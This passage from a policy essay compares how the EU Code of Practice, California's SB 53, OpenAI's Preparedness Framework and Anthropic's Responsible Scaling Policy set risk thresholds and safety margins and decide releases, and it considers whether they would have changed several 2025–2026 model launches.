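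The companies also have a reasonable argument for keeping two documents. The laws require particular information, and the areas they cover don't match the companies' own categories. OpenAI's legal document, for example, covers harmful manipulation, which the Preparedness Framework stopped tracking in 2025. A company may also be more willing to set ambitious goals if it won't be penalized for missing them.

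But that argument works better for research goals than for thresholds. A company that is confident in its thresholds could copy them into the legal document, along with the safeguards they trigger, and leave its aspirations in the voluntary one. If it won't do this, outsiders have some reason to doubt how committed it is to the thresholds.

### The case for laws that don't set thresholds

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, has defended laws that leave technical standards to developers. On this view, officials don't yet know enough to write good rules for a technology that changes quickly, and a bad rule is hard to remove. A law can instead require companies to disclose their practices and hold them to what they disclose, while everyone learns which practices work.

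The history of the frameworks gives this view considerable support. If a legislature had copied Anthropic's 6x buffer into law in 2023, companies would now have to demonstrate a buffer that Anthropic itself couldn't measure reliably. Nuclear power is a similar case, since the NRC required a 2% allowance for decades and later couldn't find out why it had chosen 2%.

That 2% was still useful because operators who wanted to use some of it had to show the regulator what had changed. A company legally required only to follow its own framework can change a number in that framework before explaining why. Under SB 53, it has 30 days after a significant change to publish the change and the reasons for it.

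The EU Code lets a company choose its own risk tiers and safety margin, but requires it to have a margin, say what the margin covers, and stop if the risk is unacceptable. Because nobody can yet defend a particular figure, this seems better than either a fixed number or a duty to keep whatever promises a company makes. It depends on an official being willing to say that a margin isn't appropriate, and so far no official has said so publicly about any model.

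### Who can stop a release inside a company

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews what a model can do and whether the safeguards are good enough. It then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who can reject it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the leaders' decision.

The advisory group's members work for the leaders they advise. Their advice can still be useful, and they probably understand the models better than any outsider. But Thiokol's engineers also understood the O-rings better than anyone else, and their managers overruled them within half an hour. The board's power is more useful in principle because directors don't report to the chief executive, although they depend on the staff for information and may hear about a release late.

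OpenAI has also begun to introduce safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. To argue that a model is safe because it has a safety margin, a company would have to state where harm begins, how far below that point the model is, and how wrong both estimates could be. Reviewers could then challenge each step. This makes a weak argument easier to spot, but doesn't prevent a company from accepting one.

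Anthropic gives outsiders a somewhat larger role, because its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve some Risk Reports. Staff can also report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously.

Anonymous reporting might have helped before the *Challenger* launch, when a worried Thiokol manager didn't tell the right people. Employees of AI developers can now also report concerns outside the company, through the EU AI Office's whistleblower channel.

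### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to the arrangement. The Indian news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. It is unclear how far either company has carried out its commitment.

An embedded evaluator could see test results before a release, watch how the company elicits a model's abilities, and ask why a threshold changed. This would provide several details missing from Anthropic's changelog, such as when staff first proposed a revision and what results they had seen by then. METR's review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, appeared after the public had used the model for weeks.

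How well evaluators can protect the public depends largely on the terms they work under. An evaluator who can't publish without the company's consent protects the public mainly by persuading the company, and one whom the company pays and can dismiss may be reluctant to object. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long had inspectors who work at nuclear plants, but they report to the commission, which can shut a plant down. The AI companies' pledges don't give evaluators that power.

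Later that month, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. NDTV Profit reports that the accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Most of the signatories already had some of these measures, so the outside auditor could probably make the most difference, especially at companies that have published little about their testing.

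The table applies the four questions to the laws and the two companies' main policies.

| Measure | Who sets the threshold? | Who decides that a model has crossed it? | What must follow? | What does a breach cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | The company, with a margin | The company, but the Commission can test the model | Safeguards and a new assessment before going ahead | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, if the company has broken the AI Act |
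| California's SB 53 | The company | The company | Whatever its framework promises | Up to $1 million per violation |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | OpenAI's leaders, with internal advice | Safeguards that the leaders judge sufficient | No set penalty |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Anthropic, sometimes with outside review | A Risk Report, and a delay in limited cases | No set penalty |

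### Which releases would have gone differently

Google's February 2026 update to Deep Think is the clearest case in which one of these rules could have mattered. Google first said that the existing evaluations applied because the underlying model was the same. But the Code mentions an increase in the computing a model uses when it answers as a possible reason for a new assessment. If a deliberate change like this materially affects what the model can do, the company must finish a full assessment before releasing it. Google's first reply would therefore not have been enough. Its second reply, that it had done further evaluations, might have been enough, and the AI Office could have asked to see them.

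The Code already applied to new models when Claude Opus 4.5 came within 2% of a warning sign for biological weapons in November 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce it until August 2026. With enforcement in place, Anthropic would have had to tell the AI Office what margin it was relying on. It might well have released the model anyway, but it would have been harder to describe the result only as "less clear" than it would like.

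The Code would have ruled out the kind of limit xAI set for Grok Code Fast 1, because tiers have to refer to a model's abilities and xAI's limit covered only how often a model gave dishonest answers. Under the Code, a company should also settle its framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market, but xAI published its limit only one week before. The Code applies only to the most advanced models, so it may not have covered this one.

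An outside decision about what OpenAI's framework meant could have delayed the release of GPT-5.3-Codex until OpenAI added the disputed safeguards. California's attorney general already had the power to seek penalties for a breach, but he could act only after the release, and OpenAI could keep selling the model while he investigated.

The new rules would probably have changed little about Astra. OpenAI treated the threshold as crossed, added safeguards and limited access, in line with the Code. The main difference is that OpenAI would have had to detail the safety margin in a Model Report for Astra, and so work out how much to allow for safeguards that fail. OpenAI claims no such margin for cybersecurity in its public system card.

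Anthropic narrowed its threshold for novel weapons two weeks before it released Claude Mythos 5, and none of these measures would clearly have stopped it. The Code requires a company to record how and why it changed its framework, and Anthropic published a reason. Someone outside the company would have needed the power to reject the new wording to hold the model to the February version, but neither the Code nor SB 53 requires a company to get approval before it revises a threshold.
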